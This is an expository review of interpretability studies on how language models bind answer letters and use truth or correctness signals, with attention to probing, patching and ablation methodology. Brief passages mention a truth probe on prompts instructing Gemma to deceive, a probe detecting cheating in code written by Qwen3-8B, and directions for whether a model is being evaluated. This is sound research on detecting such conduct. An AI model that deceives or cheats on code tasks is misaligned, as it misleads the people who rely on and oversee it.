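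Some attention heads, which the team calls correct letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. It isn't obvious how they find the right letter, because each letter comes before its option's text and the model can attend only to earlier tokens. The activations at "B" therefore contain no information about option B's text. The team proposes that another kind of head, a content gatherer, first copies information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt, and that the correct letter heads then use this information as their query. The main content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, has a large effect on the answer, mostly through the correct letter heads.

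The query might specify a place in the list, such as "the second item". When the team kept only three dimensions of the queries and keys, the correct letter heads worked as well as before on ordinary questions. If those dimensions encoded only a place in the list, they should work with any labels. But when the team replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads contributed almost nothing. So the place in the list explains part of what these heads do, but some of what they do is specific to the usual letters.

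Wiegreffe and colleagues found a similarly small set of components in Olmo 7B Instruct. They took pairs of prompts with the right option in different places and copied the activations at the last token from one run to the other. On the colour questions, the answer switched at layer 24. That layer also mattered most on HellaSwag, where the team traced its effect to a single attention head. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers first favoured A to D, which weren't in the prompt, and the right label took over only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when the right option was in the same place in both prompts but one used letters and the other numbers. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may supply the position of the answer and layer 29 the label at that position.

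### Position first, letter later

Most of these interventions act at the end of the prompt, so they can miss a choice the model makes earlier. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) examines earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. It uses 100 four-option colour questions ("This object is white. What color is this object?") and 2,365 four-option science questions from ARC-Easy. Each prompt puts the options on separate lines and ends with "Answer: (".

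Their first probe reads the activations at the newline after each option and predicts whether that option is right. The newline comes after both the letter and the text, so its activations can combine the two. They trained the probe on 90 percent of the ARC-Easy questions and tested it on the rest. It was weak in early layers and strong from the middle layers on. Without retraining, it also ranked the right option first on every colour question from layer 12 on in Llama and layer 20 on in Qwen. The colour questions are an easy test, though, because the right colour is the only option that appears in the question.

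The second probe predicts which of the four options the model will choose, from positions after the whole list. It worked well in middle layers at the newline after the last option, but only in later layers at the tokens of "Answer: (".

Since A always came first in the training prompts, this probe could have been detecting either the position of the right text or its letter. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters and leaving the texts in place. If "white" stays first but its letter changes from A to C, a probe that detects position should still pick the first option, and one that detects the letter should pick C. Without retraining, the probe at the newline followed the position in the middle layers and failed to predict the letter. Near the end of the prompt, the late-layer probes followed the letter and failed to predict the position. The position of the right text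 is therefore decodable before its letter.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar order of steps in a task where a model has to recall which attribute belongs to which entity. One set of attention heads carries an abstract marker for the pair, and a later set retrieves the token.

### What happened when the signals were changed

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these signals. Take a first prompt with "(A) white, (B) grey" and a second with "(A) grey, (B) white", where white is right in both. The model answers A to the first and B to the second. The experimenter copies activations from the first run into the second and measures how far the logit of A, $\ell$, returns to its original value:

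$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}} - \ell_{\text{second}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch has no effect, and 1 means full recovery. The patch acts at the newlines after the two swapped options. It changes either the whole activation vector or only its component along the first probe's direction $w$, by adding $(w^\top h_{\text{first}} - w^\top h_{\text{second}})\,w$. The options can be matched by text, so that white's activations go to white, or by letter, so that A's activations go to A. Another version of the test keeps the texts in place and moves only the letters.

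| Model | What moved | Options matched by | One direction | Whole vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | Text | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letters | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Texts | Text | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Texts | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | Text | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letters | Letter | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Texts | Text | 0.00 | 0.71 |
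| Qwen3-8B | Texts | Letter | 0.38 | 0.91 |

Changing the single direction worked at least partly in all four cases where the options were matched by letter, but failed in all four where they were matched by text. Wong and colleagues infer that the activations at the newline contain both detailed information about the text and a smaller component tied to the letter, which later layers may use for binding. They also warn that one direction may not be enough to capture how the model evaluates an option.

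A simpler explanation for the failures is that copying the direction's value from white to white changes almost nothing. White is the right answer in both prompts, so a direction that measures correctness should have nearly the same value there in both runs. Matching by letter instead gives grey the high value that belonged to white, and the model moves towards grey's letter. On this reading, the failed patches don't show that the signal belongs to the letter, and the successful ones are evidence that a correctness signal at the options can influence the answer. The size of that influence is unclear, because faithfulness tracks the logit of one letter, and a score of 0.45 doesn't show how many answers flipped.

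The team also patched the directions used by the second probe, which identifies the winning option. This had a strong effect at the final "(", but almost none at "Answer" or at the newline after the list. When only the letters move, patching at the newline should have little effect, because the winning text is in the same position in both prompts. But it also had almost no effect when the texts moved and the winning position changed, even though the winner can be decoded at the newline. The model may instead go back to the individual options when it has to answer, as Chinchilla's content gatherers appear to do.

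### Separating position and letter in MIB

Mueller and colleagues built the same distinction into MIB's multiple-choice task. They hypothesise that the model first computes the answer's position and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the original question labels its options A to D and the answer is first, while a variant labels them Q, Z, R and X and the answer is third. If the experimenter copies only the position from the variant, the model should print C, the third letter of the original list. If the experimenter copies the letter, it should print R. Variants that keep the letters A to D can't separate these cases, since both would give C.

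They scored how often the model's output matched the prediction, using only questions that it answered correctly in both versions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B at the best layer, on their sets of 260 colour questions and about 5,000 ARC-Easy questions, each divided into training and test parts:

| What is copied | Colours, position | Colours, letter | ARC-Easy, position | ARC-Easy, letter |
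| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directions trained for the purpose | 93% | 99% | 84% | 99% |
| Selected SAE features | 66% | 99% | 67% | 94% |
| Whole vector | 69% | 100% | 72% | 100% |

The first row uses distributed alignment search, which trains directions so that copying them has the predicted effect. Its success on separate test questions supports the two-step account, although it has an advantage over the other methods because it optimises for the predicted answers. In the second row, the selected features controlled the letter almost perfectly but the position much less well. An experimenter who picks SAE features by their effect on the printed answer could therefore easily end up with features for the letter.

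### The dispute over a "correct answer feature"

If the activations at each option contain a score for how correct that option is, a model could answer by finding the option with the highest score. In preliminary notes from Anthropic (*Circuits Updates*), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that find the right option through "correct answer" features. They cite *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) for the mechanism.

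The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* disputes that this can be the main mechanism, because the model would have to compute such a score at the end of each option, which is sometimes too early. If the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model cannot score the first hand until it has read the second. If the question comes after all the options, the model cannot score any of them as it reads them. Some models still answer such prompts well.

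The author compared four-option prompts with the question first and with the options first, in three cases where accuracy was at least 90 percent in both orders: Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on vocabulary questions, and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on questions that ask which option is a given word. In each case, the heads that together supplied 80 percent of the direct effect on the right letter were nearly the same for both orders, and the top heads ranked in the same order. The heads can't be using correctness scores when the options come first, so the author concludes that they probably don't mainly use those scores when the question comes first either.

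The timing argument is sound and rules out a score at each option as the only mechanism. The evidence from the heads is weaker, because ranking heads by direct effect tends to select those that output the letter. These heads could be the same in both orders even if the model chose the option differently. In Chinchilla, the main content gatherer head acted mostly through other heads, so a ranking by direct effect understates its importance. The author acknowledges that a "correct answer" feature could work through indirect effects or through the same heads.

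Requiring high accuracy in both orders excludes the cases where losing an early score might lower accuracy most. On one of the post's question sets, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 91.6 percent with the question first to 55.2 percent with the options first. On another, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's accuracy fell from 80.8 to 44.4 percent. The loss of a useful early score could explain these drops, but so could other causes, such as unfamiliarity with the prompt format.

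Wong and colleagues' first probe doesn't settle the dispute, because correctness could be decodable at the options without affecting the model's choice. Their letter-matched patches are better evidence, since moving the signal also moved the answer's logit. But the model could respond to the signal without depending on it. Removing the signal at every option would test for that dependence. If accuracy barely fell on question-first prompts, the model would have another way to choose, perhaps the one it uses when the options come first. Both mechanisms could well operate in the same model.

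### Heads behind a preference for certain labels

Accuracy can also depend on which set of labels the question uses. This bias differs from the preference for a single letter or position that reordering the options reveals. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, compared the labels A to D with i to iv, 1 to 4 and x1 to x4 on MMLU and the reading benchmark RACE. On one part of RACE, Mistral-7B scored 80.4 percent with A to D and 54.5 percent with i to iv.

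To find the cause, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on the same question with different labels, and measured the change in the logit. In Llama 2 7B, only a few heads had a sizeable effect, almost all of them between layers 15 and 25. The two strongest attended mainly to the labels, while heads with small effects spread their attention over the question and the option texts. The team then changed the 32 heads with the largest effects and measured accuracy on MMLU:

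| Change to the heads | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | 25.5% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Output set to zero | 34.5% | 32.5% | 38.8% | 36.0% |
| Output pushed away from its average | 38.1% | 35.9% | 38.1% | 39.5% |

Setting the heads to zero improved accuracy with the labels i to iv by 7 points, so these heads had been obscuring usable information about the answer. With A to D, it lowered accuracy by 2 points, so the same heads also help the model somewhat in answering correctly. The last row shows Yang and colleagues' own correction, which treats a head's average output over many questions and label sets as its bias and amplifies whatever differs from that average. This correction cut the gap between the best and worst labels from 13.6 to 3.7 points.

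Like Chinchilla's correct letter heads, these heads attend to the labels, but nobody has shown that they serve the same function. MLPs can also be involved. According to Wiegreffe and colleagues, Li and Gao greatly reduced GPT-2's preference for the letter A by changing a single vector in an MLP.

### Where to intervene and which format to use

An experimenter testing whether a model uses some knowledge should intervene before the model's representation starts to track the answer letter, for example while the model reads the question and options. A late-layer change at the final "(" acts on a representation that already tracks the letter. A probe trained there on ordinary prompts may have learned a direction for "B", and ablating that direction would flip answers regardless of the question's subject. Shuffling the letters, as cross-encoding tests do, can reveal this. Layer numbers from one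 model are a poor guide to another, and even within Olmo the decisive layer moved from 24 to 29 when the labels changed.

If a study isn't about how models choose letters, another format may be simpler. A True/False question doesn't require the model to look up a label, though the model still has to turn its judgement into one of two words and may favour one of them. Scoring the text of each option also avoids letters, and it revealed knowledge in Chinchilla 7B that its letter answers didn't show.

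When letters are necessary, colour copying can serve as a control for binding. The experimenter runs it with the same labels and layout, before and after the intervention. If an ablation lowers accuracy on ARC but not on colour copying, damage to binding is a less likely explanation. It remains possible because copying a colour is so easy that a model may still succeed with weakened binding. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that even a model that bound letters almost perfectly on the colour questions had smaller margins on harder benchmarks, so the same damage could change answers there but not on the colour questions.

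## Removing features and counting changed answers

Tiwari and colleagues used True/False questions to test whether the features that a truth probe weights most in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct are also the ones that affect the model's answers. These questions avoid one complication because the model doesn't have to match an option with a letter. They found that the two sets of features mostly differ. Removing a partly different set from the one the probe weights most changes the answers more often, but it's less clear what those features represent.

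### How the experiment works

The team built its probe with Bürger and colleagues' method, using Gemma's layer-20 activations at the last token of the prompt that told it to deceive. Six of the twelve statement sets are affirmative, and the other six are negated versions of the same material. A regression on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it is negated, yields a separate direction for truth, $w$. The projection $w^\top h$ separates true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

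The team then rewrote this projection in terms of sparse autoencoder features:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i c_i, \qquad c_i = w^\top d_i,$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $d_i$ is its direction. One ranking orders the 16,384 features by $|c_i|$, their alignment with the probe. The other orders them by $A_i$, the average absolute gradient of the True-minus-False margin $M$. The top 200 features of the two rankings have 22 in common, or 11 percent, where chance would give about 2. For the top 16, 50 and 100 the overlap is between 12 and 14 percent, and the rank correlation over all features is 0.10.

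The team used these rankings to form three equal-sized groups of features: "shared" features near the top of both rankings, "probe-only" features near the top of the probe ranking but not the gradient ranking, and random features. They ablated each group and counted how many answers flipped, checking only that the output was still True or False.

Removing a group $S$ changes the margin and the probe's readout by

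$$\Delta M \approx -\sum_{i \in S} f_i \frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}, \qquad \Delta(w^\top h) = -\sum_{i \in S} f_i c_i.$$

Both changes depend on $f_i$, which neither ranking takes into account. A feature can rank near the top of either one and still be inactive on almost every statement, and removing it has no effect on those statements.

### Which features changed the answers

In the main run, removing 16 shared features flipped 13 percent of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Probe-only features flipped 6 percent and random ones 1 percent. Further runs compared several sets of 16 features with the removal of the whole probe direction. These are averages over five seeds with 600 statements each:

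| What is removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's readout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 40% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 5% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

For the second row, the team trained a mask to reproduce the probe's readout with few features, so it favours those with a large $f_i c_i$. Removing these features changes almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. The probe therefore helps to find features that affect the answers, but alignment with it is a poor guide unless one also considers how active the features are.

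The advantage of shared over probe-only features comes partly from how the team selected them. The team chose the shared features for their effect on the True/False margin and excluded features with a large effect from the probe-only group. Selection doesn't explain the whole advantage, because the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4 percent of answers. The three groups ranked in the same order in a separate five-seed test, at 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 percent. On the held-out half of the statements, shared features flipped 12.2 percent and probe-only features 8.5 percent, a much smaller gap than in the headline figures.

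### A truth signal or a push towards "False"

On 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True. Tiwari and colleagues argue that the features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them pushes the answer towards False. They treat the consistent direction as a sign that the features are causal.

But Gemma had answered True to 710 of the 800 statements before the ablation. The flip rate was 12.1 percent for True answers and 4.4 percent for False ones. If both kinds of answer had been equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have been from True to False and about 10 from False to True. The actual counts differed only slightly from these, at 86 and 4.

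Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent, a net loss of 58 right answers. Every flip on a True/False question either gains or loses a right answer, so the 90 flips must have been 74 losses and 16 gains. At least 70 of the 86 changes to False were therefore on true statements. In those cases the model followed the instruction to deceive only after the ablation.

If half of the 800 statements were true, Gemma answered True to 79 percent of the true ones and 98.5 percent of the false ones before the ablation, and to 61.5 and 95.5 percent afterwards. The gap between true and false statements grew from 19.5 to 34 points, and the probe's readout barely changed. So although the shared features may carry some evidence of truth, the model still had information about which statements were true after they were removed, and its answers depended on that information more than before.

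A general shift towards the word "False" could produce much the same flips. It would change the True answers with the smallest margins, and these are likely to be on true statements, where the instruction to deceive conflicts with the facts. Tiwari and colleagues come close to this reading in a figure caption, where they write that the shared features control a "fixed output bias" and not factual correctness. But a few answers changed to True, which raising the score of "False" can't cause on its own. In a breakdown of 840 statements by category, 61 answers changed to False and 7 to True, and all 7 were on negated statements. For negated translations, 5 of the 9 flips were to True.

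Relabelling the answers would help show whether the features act on the word "False". The experimenter could tell the model to write "blue" to call a statement true and "green" to call it false, and swap the two words in half of the prompts. If the features do act on the word "False", the ablation should no longer move answers towards whichever word means false. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly labels the truth, the prescribed action and the answer token separately. In its version without a codebook, the last two always coincide, as they do in the Gemma experiment.

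Relabelling separates the word from its meaning, but the ablation could also make the model more likely to call any statement false. Relabelling can't detect this bias, because it would also follow the meaning of the labels. To detect it, the experimenter has to compare margins on true and false statements. Removing evidence of truth should lower the True margin mainly on true statements, whereas a general bias towards "false" should lower it on both.

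Setting a feature to zero can itself bias a model toward one answer. Suppose a feature has strength 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to the True margin.

| Feature set to | Margin change, true statement | Margin change, false statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3, the midpoint | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The midpoint removes only the difference between true and false statements. Zero also removes the part that both have in common, which pushes every answer towards False. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this problem on a scale. If a component has value $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its counterpart with the opposite truth value, setting it to $v$ amounts to a dose of

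$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 sets the component to its value on the counterpart. In the example, setting the feature to zero on a true statement is a dose of −3. The feature then indicates falsehood much more strongly than it does on a false statement.

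### What a control intervention has to match

A control intervention should disturb the model as much as the real one without targeting the same information. Removing random SAE features usually disturbs the model too little, because most of them are inactive on any one text and removing those changes nothing. The 16 features most aligned with the probe are a stricter control. Removing them took away 13.9 percent of the length of the activation vector, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared features, but changed about half as many answers. So the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the effect of removing the shared features.

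A closer control matches the ablation in everything except its relation to the content. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses such controls for an image model. They have the same length and position as the real change, and one also keeps the size of every number but reverses signs. For SAE features, an experimenter could remove random features that are active on the same statement and adjust the strength until the total change equals that of the real ablation.

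One random draw isn't enough, even if it's the right size. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept small sets of random directions in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and deleted the rest. Performance varied so much between draws that keeping only three random directions sometimes matched the full model's performance. A researcher who relied on one such draw could wrongly conclude that the tested feature is irrelevant.

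Elazar and colleagues added another kind of control to their tests on BERT. After removing a property, they supplied its correct value again and checked whether performance recovered, as it should if the missing information caused the damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) applied both kinds of control to iterative nullspace projection, the repeated probe-and-remove procedure from those tests. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property. This did not happen with two methods that remove properties more precisely, and performance also recovered better with them when the correct values were supplied.

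### Necessary and sufficient features

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary, meaning that removing it changes the answer. Steering and activation patching test whether it is sufficient, meaning that adding it or copying it in changes the answer with the rest of the model left as it was. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model can get the same information from two places, changing one may alter the answer, but deleting it may not.

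Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, claim both properties for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. They fitted it on 200 TruthfulQA questions and used it to steer six instruction-tuned models as the models wrote free-text answers to the other 617. They then compared the error rates at the two ends of the steering range. An answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the listed correct answers than with the incorrect ones. Qwen2-7B had an error rate of 0.61 when steered against the direction and 0.52 when steered along it.

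| Model | Learned direction | Random direction | Orthogonal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The table gives the fall in the error rate, in percentage points. In Gemma, both controls raised the error rate by more than the learned direction lowered it. Cho and colleagues subtract the orthogonal control's effect from the learned direction's effect and report a specificity of 7.3 points for Gemma, more than half of which comes from the control. The two controls are also not independent evidence, because the orthogonal direction is the random one with its component along the learned direction removed, and in thousands of dimensions that component is tiny.

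With 617 questions and the unpaired test that the paper uses for Qwen2-7B, an effect must be at least roughly 5.5 points to be significant at the 5 percent level. The effects in the two Qwen models and Llama-3.2-1B are that large, and those in the other three models aren't, although a paired test might detect smaller effects. This is fair evidence that the direction can change answers in some of these models. The scoring adds uncertainty because it depends on how much an answer's wording overlaps with the listed answers, and steering could change the wording without changing what the answer claims.

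In the test of necessity, erasing the direction from Qwen2-7B's activations lowered the AUC of a correctness probe from 0.908 to 0.505. This shows that the probe needs the direction, but the test never measured the model's answers without it. The paper's estimate that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions has the same limitation, because those interventions changed the predictions of a classifier trained on stored activations.

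In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested a version of Mamba-130M trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Copying activations at layer 22 from another run recovered 97.5 percent of the difference in logits between the two runs, but deleting a single probe direction did no clear damage at any layer. The activations at layer 22 were nearly enough to determine the answer, although no single direction found by the probe was necessary for it.

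### When removing a feature changes almost nothing

Usama and Chang argue from a null result that language models encode whether their answers are correct but hardly use this information. They drew 800 problems equally from GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, which mixes free numerical answers with multiple-choice material. A linear probe trained to predict whether one model would be right also predicted this for other models with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions flipped 1.5 percent of answers on the five problems that all 14 models solved, which is about one of 70 answers.

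On the larger set of problems that at least ten models solved, the team tested eight models on 60 to 100 problems each and found flip rates between 3 and 7 percent. They report no comparison with random directions, so it isn't clear whether removing the feature had a small effect or whether any disturbance would change as many answers. There is also no strong reason to expect an effect, because a probe that predicts success could be detecting the problem's difficulty, which a model doesn't need to use to choose an answer.

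The team also switched off whole attention heads in six models, using 30 problems that each model had solved. Switching off the most influential head in Qwen-2.5-1.5B changed the answers to 63 percent of them, compared with 5 percent for the correctness directions. The team attributes this to the general importance of the heads. A head can be necessary for producing any answer without having anything to do with correctness, so without a suitable control, a large flip rate is no more specific to correctness than a small one.

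A null result is stronger evidence that a model doesn't use some information if all of that information was removed, but often some remains. In Jiang's simplest example, activations store a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe recovers $y$ perfectly. Whether the model's answers get worse depends on which copy it was using.

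Jiang checked for this in small models trained on three tasks with fixed labels, such as odd or even. After the probe's direction was removed, a new probe was about as accurate as the old one in every case tested. On the odd/even task and a task about combining permutations, removing one direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 percent. Removing directions repeatedly, until no linear probe succeeded or 100 directions were gone, lowered accuracy above chance by between 78 and 98 percent in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by under 4 percent. A researcher who stopped after one direction would have wrongly concluded that the models didn't use this information, when they depended on it heavily.

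One run produced a convincing null result. In a Mamba model on the odd/even task, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, yet the model still solved the task. Even so, the information could have remained in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the model could have computed the answer elsewhere.

Jiang rightly concludes that neither a large nor a small drop in performance from removing one direction shows whether the model needs the information. But if removing a direction does far more damage than removing matched random directions, the model uses something along that direction, even if another copy exists. This is enough to show that a particular feature affects the answer. Refitting the probe matters most when the answers don't change.

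Researchers can also remove something that never held the signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe that detects cheating in code written by Qwen3-8B, and the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 percent of the probe's margin. Removing 50 selected features flipped 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but 2.1 percent on the real activations. The same can happen with a direction computed as the average difference between two groups of texts. If the honest texts are also more formal than the dishonest ones, the direction may mostly encode formality, and removing it can leave the honesty signal in place.

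Later layers can make up for what an ablation removes, which researchers call self-repair. A backup component may look unimportant while the main components are working, so *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main components first and then looks for others whose removal has become more damaging.

Ahmad and colleagues offer another explanation for apparent repair. They studied True/False judgements in four models, including the Gemma model that Tiwari and colleagues used, and measured the margin in favour of the right answer. In Gemma, two neurons carry 53.9 percent of the total effect on that margin. A neuron in layer 38 opposes them even in the unmodified model, where its contribution, summed over a true statement and its false counterpart, is −2.1. As the team lowered the dose on the two main neurons step by step, eventually well past their values from the opposite statement, this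 contribution rose to +3.9. The rise was roughly linear up to those values, which suggests that the neuron always responds this way rather than switching on when something breaks. Of 81 later components tested, 68 responded to the dose, 52 of them by opposing the main neurons, though the team had picked these components for their connection to words about truth.

Suppose a feature adds 3 to the margin directly and a later neuron always cancels a third of that. Removing the feature lowers the margin by 2, not 3. The ablation correctly measures how much the answer depends on the feature overall, but understates the feature's direct contribution.

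The effects of features that push in opposite directions can also cancel when the features are removed together. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing the 96 highest-ranked shared features from Gemma flipped 31 percent of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10 percent, because the last 30 pushed the margin the other way. Removing the features in smaller groups reveals this cancellation. A team that tested only the full set would have missed most of the effect.

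The answers may also be too stable to flip. Two of Tiwari and colleagues' twelve categories, animal classes and negated inventors, had no flips among 70 statements each, probably because their margins were already large before the ablation. Usama and Chang chose problems that most models solve, which also favours large margins. In such cases the ablation may have weakened every answer without changing any, and only the margins would show it.

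## When a probe finds what the answer does not show

A model can give the same answer to every question even when its activations distinguish the questions where that answer is right from those where it is wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a clear example in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. They gave it 1,200 logic problems, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion follows. The conclusion followed in half of the problems. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50 percent, but a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964.

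The problems come from 30 proof structures, each written out on 20 topics. An invalid conclusion differs from the valid one by a single edit, usually a negation. The team trained the probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30, so its accuracy couldn't come from training on the structure being tested. When the team swapped the two answer options, the model still answered YES every time, so its answer doesn't depend on their order.

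Some of the probe's success does not depend on logic. Without the premises in the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, presumably because many of the edited conclusions are implausible in themselves. Role swaps are a better test because they keep the same words and exchange who did what (as in "Anna trained Ben" and "Ben trained Anna"). The probe scored 0.592 on role swaps without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the activations carry information about whether the conclusion follows, though less than the headline figure suggests.

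### How a constant offset hides a good ranking

The model computes the logit of each word as the product of its final activations $h$ with a fixed vector for that word. The margin is therefore

$$M = u_{\text{YES}}^\top h - u_{\text{NO}}^\top h = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}})^\top h,$$

and the forced choice depends on the activations only through the sign of this one number, with YES for a positive margin. The AUC depends only on how often a valid conclusion has a higher margin than an invalid one. Adding a constant to every margin can change every answer, but it can't change the AUC.

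Take six conclusions with invented margins:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 2.6 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | 1.0 | YES |
| Valid | 3.2 | YES | 0.6 | YES |
| Valid | 2.8 | YES | 0.2 | YES |
| Invalid | 3.0 | YES | 0.4 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.5 | YES | −0.1 | NO |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES | −0.4 | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 in both versions. Accuracy is 50 percent before the subtraction and 83 percent after it.

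Qwen3-0.6B behaves much like this. Without a probe or training, its margin ranks validity with an AUC of 0.887, but all 1,200 margins are positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number on 29 structures, subtracted it from the margins on the structure left out, and repeated this for every structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 percent. The fitted number was about 2.93, the point at which YES is 19 times as probable as NO, so the corrected rule counts a 90 percent probability of YES as a NO. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well and needs no answer key, but it does require knowing that half of the conclusions are valid.

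Four worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. On 1,120 problems, they reduced the offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly recentre the margins. That seems to explain the accuracy gain, but the examples also changed the order of the margins, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without them is 0.79 and a constant shift would give 1.

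An offset of this size would also distort the results of an ablation experiment. An ablation that scrambled the model's ranking of the conclusions but left the offset in place might not flip any answers. An ablation that only lowered every margin by 2.93 would flip about half the answers and raise accuracy to 81 percent, which would make it look as if the ablated feature had been suppressing the model's knowledge of logic. The AUC of the margin would change in the first case but not in the second, so measuring it before and after the ablation would distinguish them.

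### Other prompts and larger models

To test whether the offset also explains differences between prompts, the team varied the wording, answer words and option order for five models. Across 90 such configurations, the rank correlation between the size of the offset and accuracy was −0.93. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a large enough offset forces the same answer to every question, which scores 50 percent on a balanced set. A more informative result is that each model's margin AUC varied two to eight times less across prompts than its accuracy did.

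The account failed in another 30 configurations, where the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, such as B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that doesn't. With one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. Shifting the threshold can't correct a reversed ranking. The information had reached the output but was attached to the wrong letter, which is a failure of symbol binding.

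With YES and NO as the answers, the larger Qwen3 models don't have the threshold problem:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written replies are less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 contain neither YES nor NO and count as wrong. Of the rest, 93.7 percent are right. Villuri and colleagues credit the fitted threshold with raising this model's accuracy too, to 94.2 percent, but the forced choice scored 94.3 percent without it, so all of the improvement came from reading the margin instead of the text.

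The probe's lead over the margin shrinks from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. These scores come from one fixed prompt, and trends with model size can depend on the prompt. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) used 36 pairs of prompt wordings to build directions meant to capture whether a model is being evaluated, and scored them on four Qwen2.5 models. The score rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15. Noël's directions are differences between two sets of prompts, applied without training on the data they are scored on, so they are probably more fragile than a probe fitted to exact labels. Still, testing a few more prompts would make the trend in the table more convincing.

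### Three explanations and how to separate them

When a model's answers carry no information about what is right, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the AUC of the margin with that of a probe:

| Cause | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What would improve the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated threshold | High | High | Subtracting a constant, or a prompt that does so |
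| Information missed by the output direction | About 0.5 | High | Only a method with access to the activations |
| Information absent | Low | Low | Neither |

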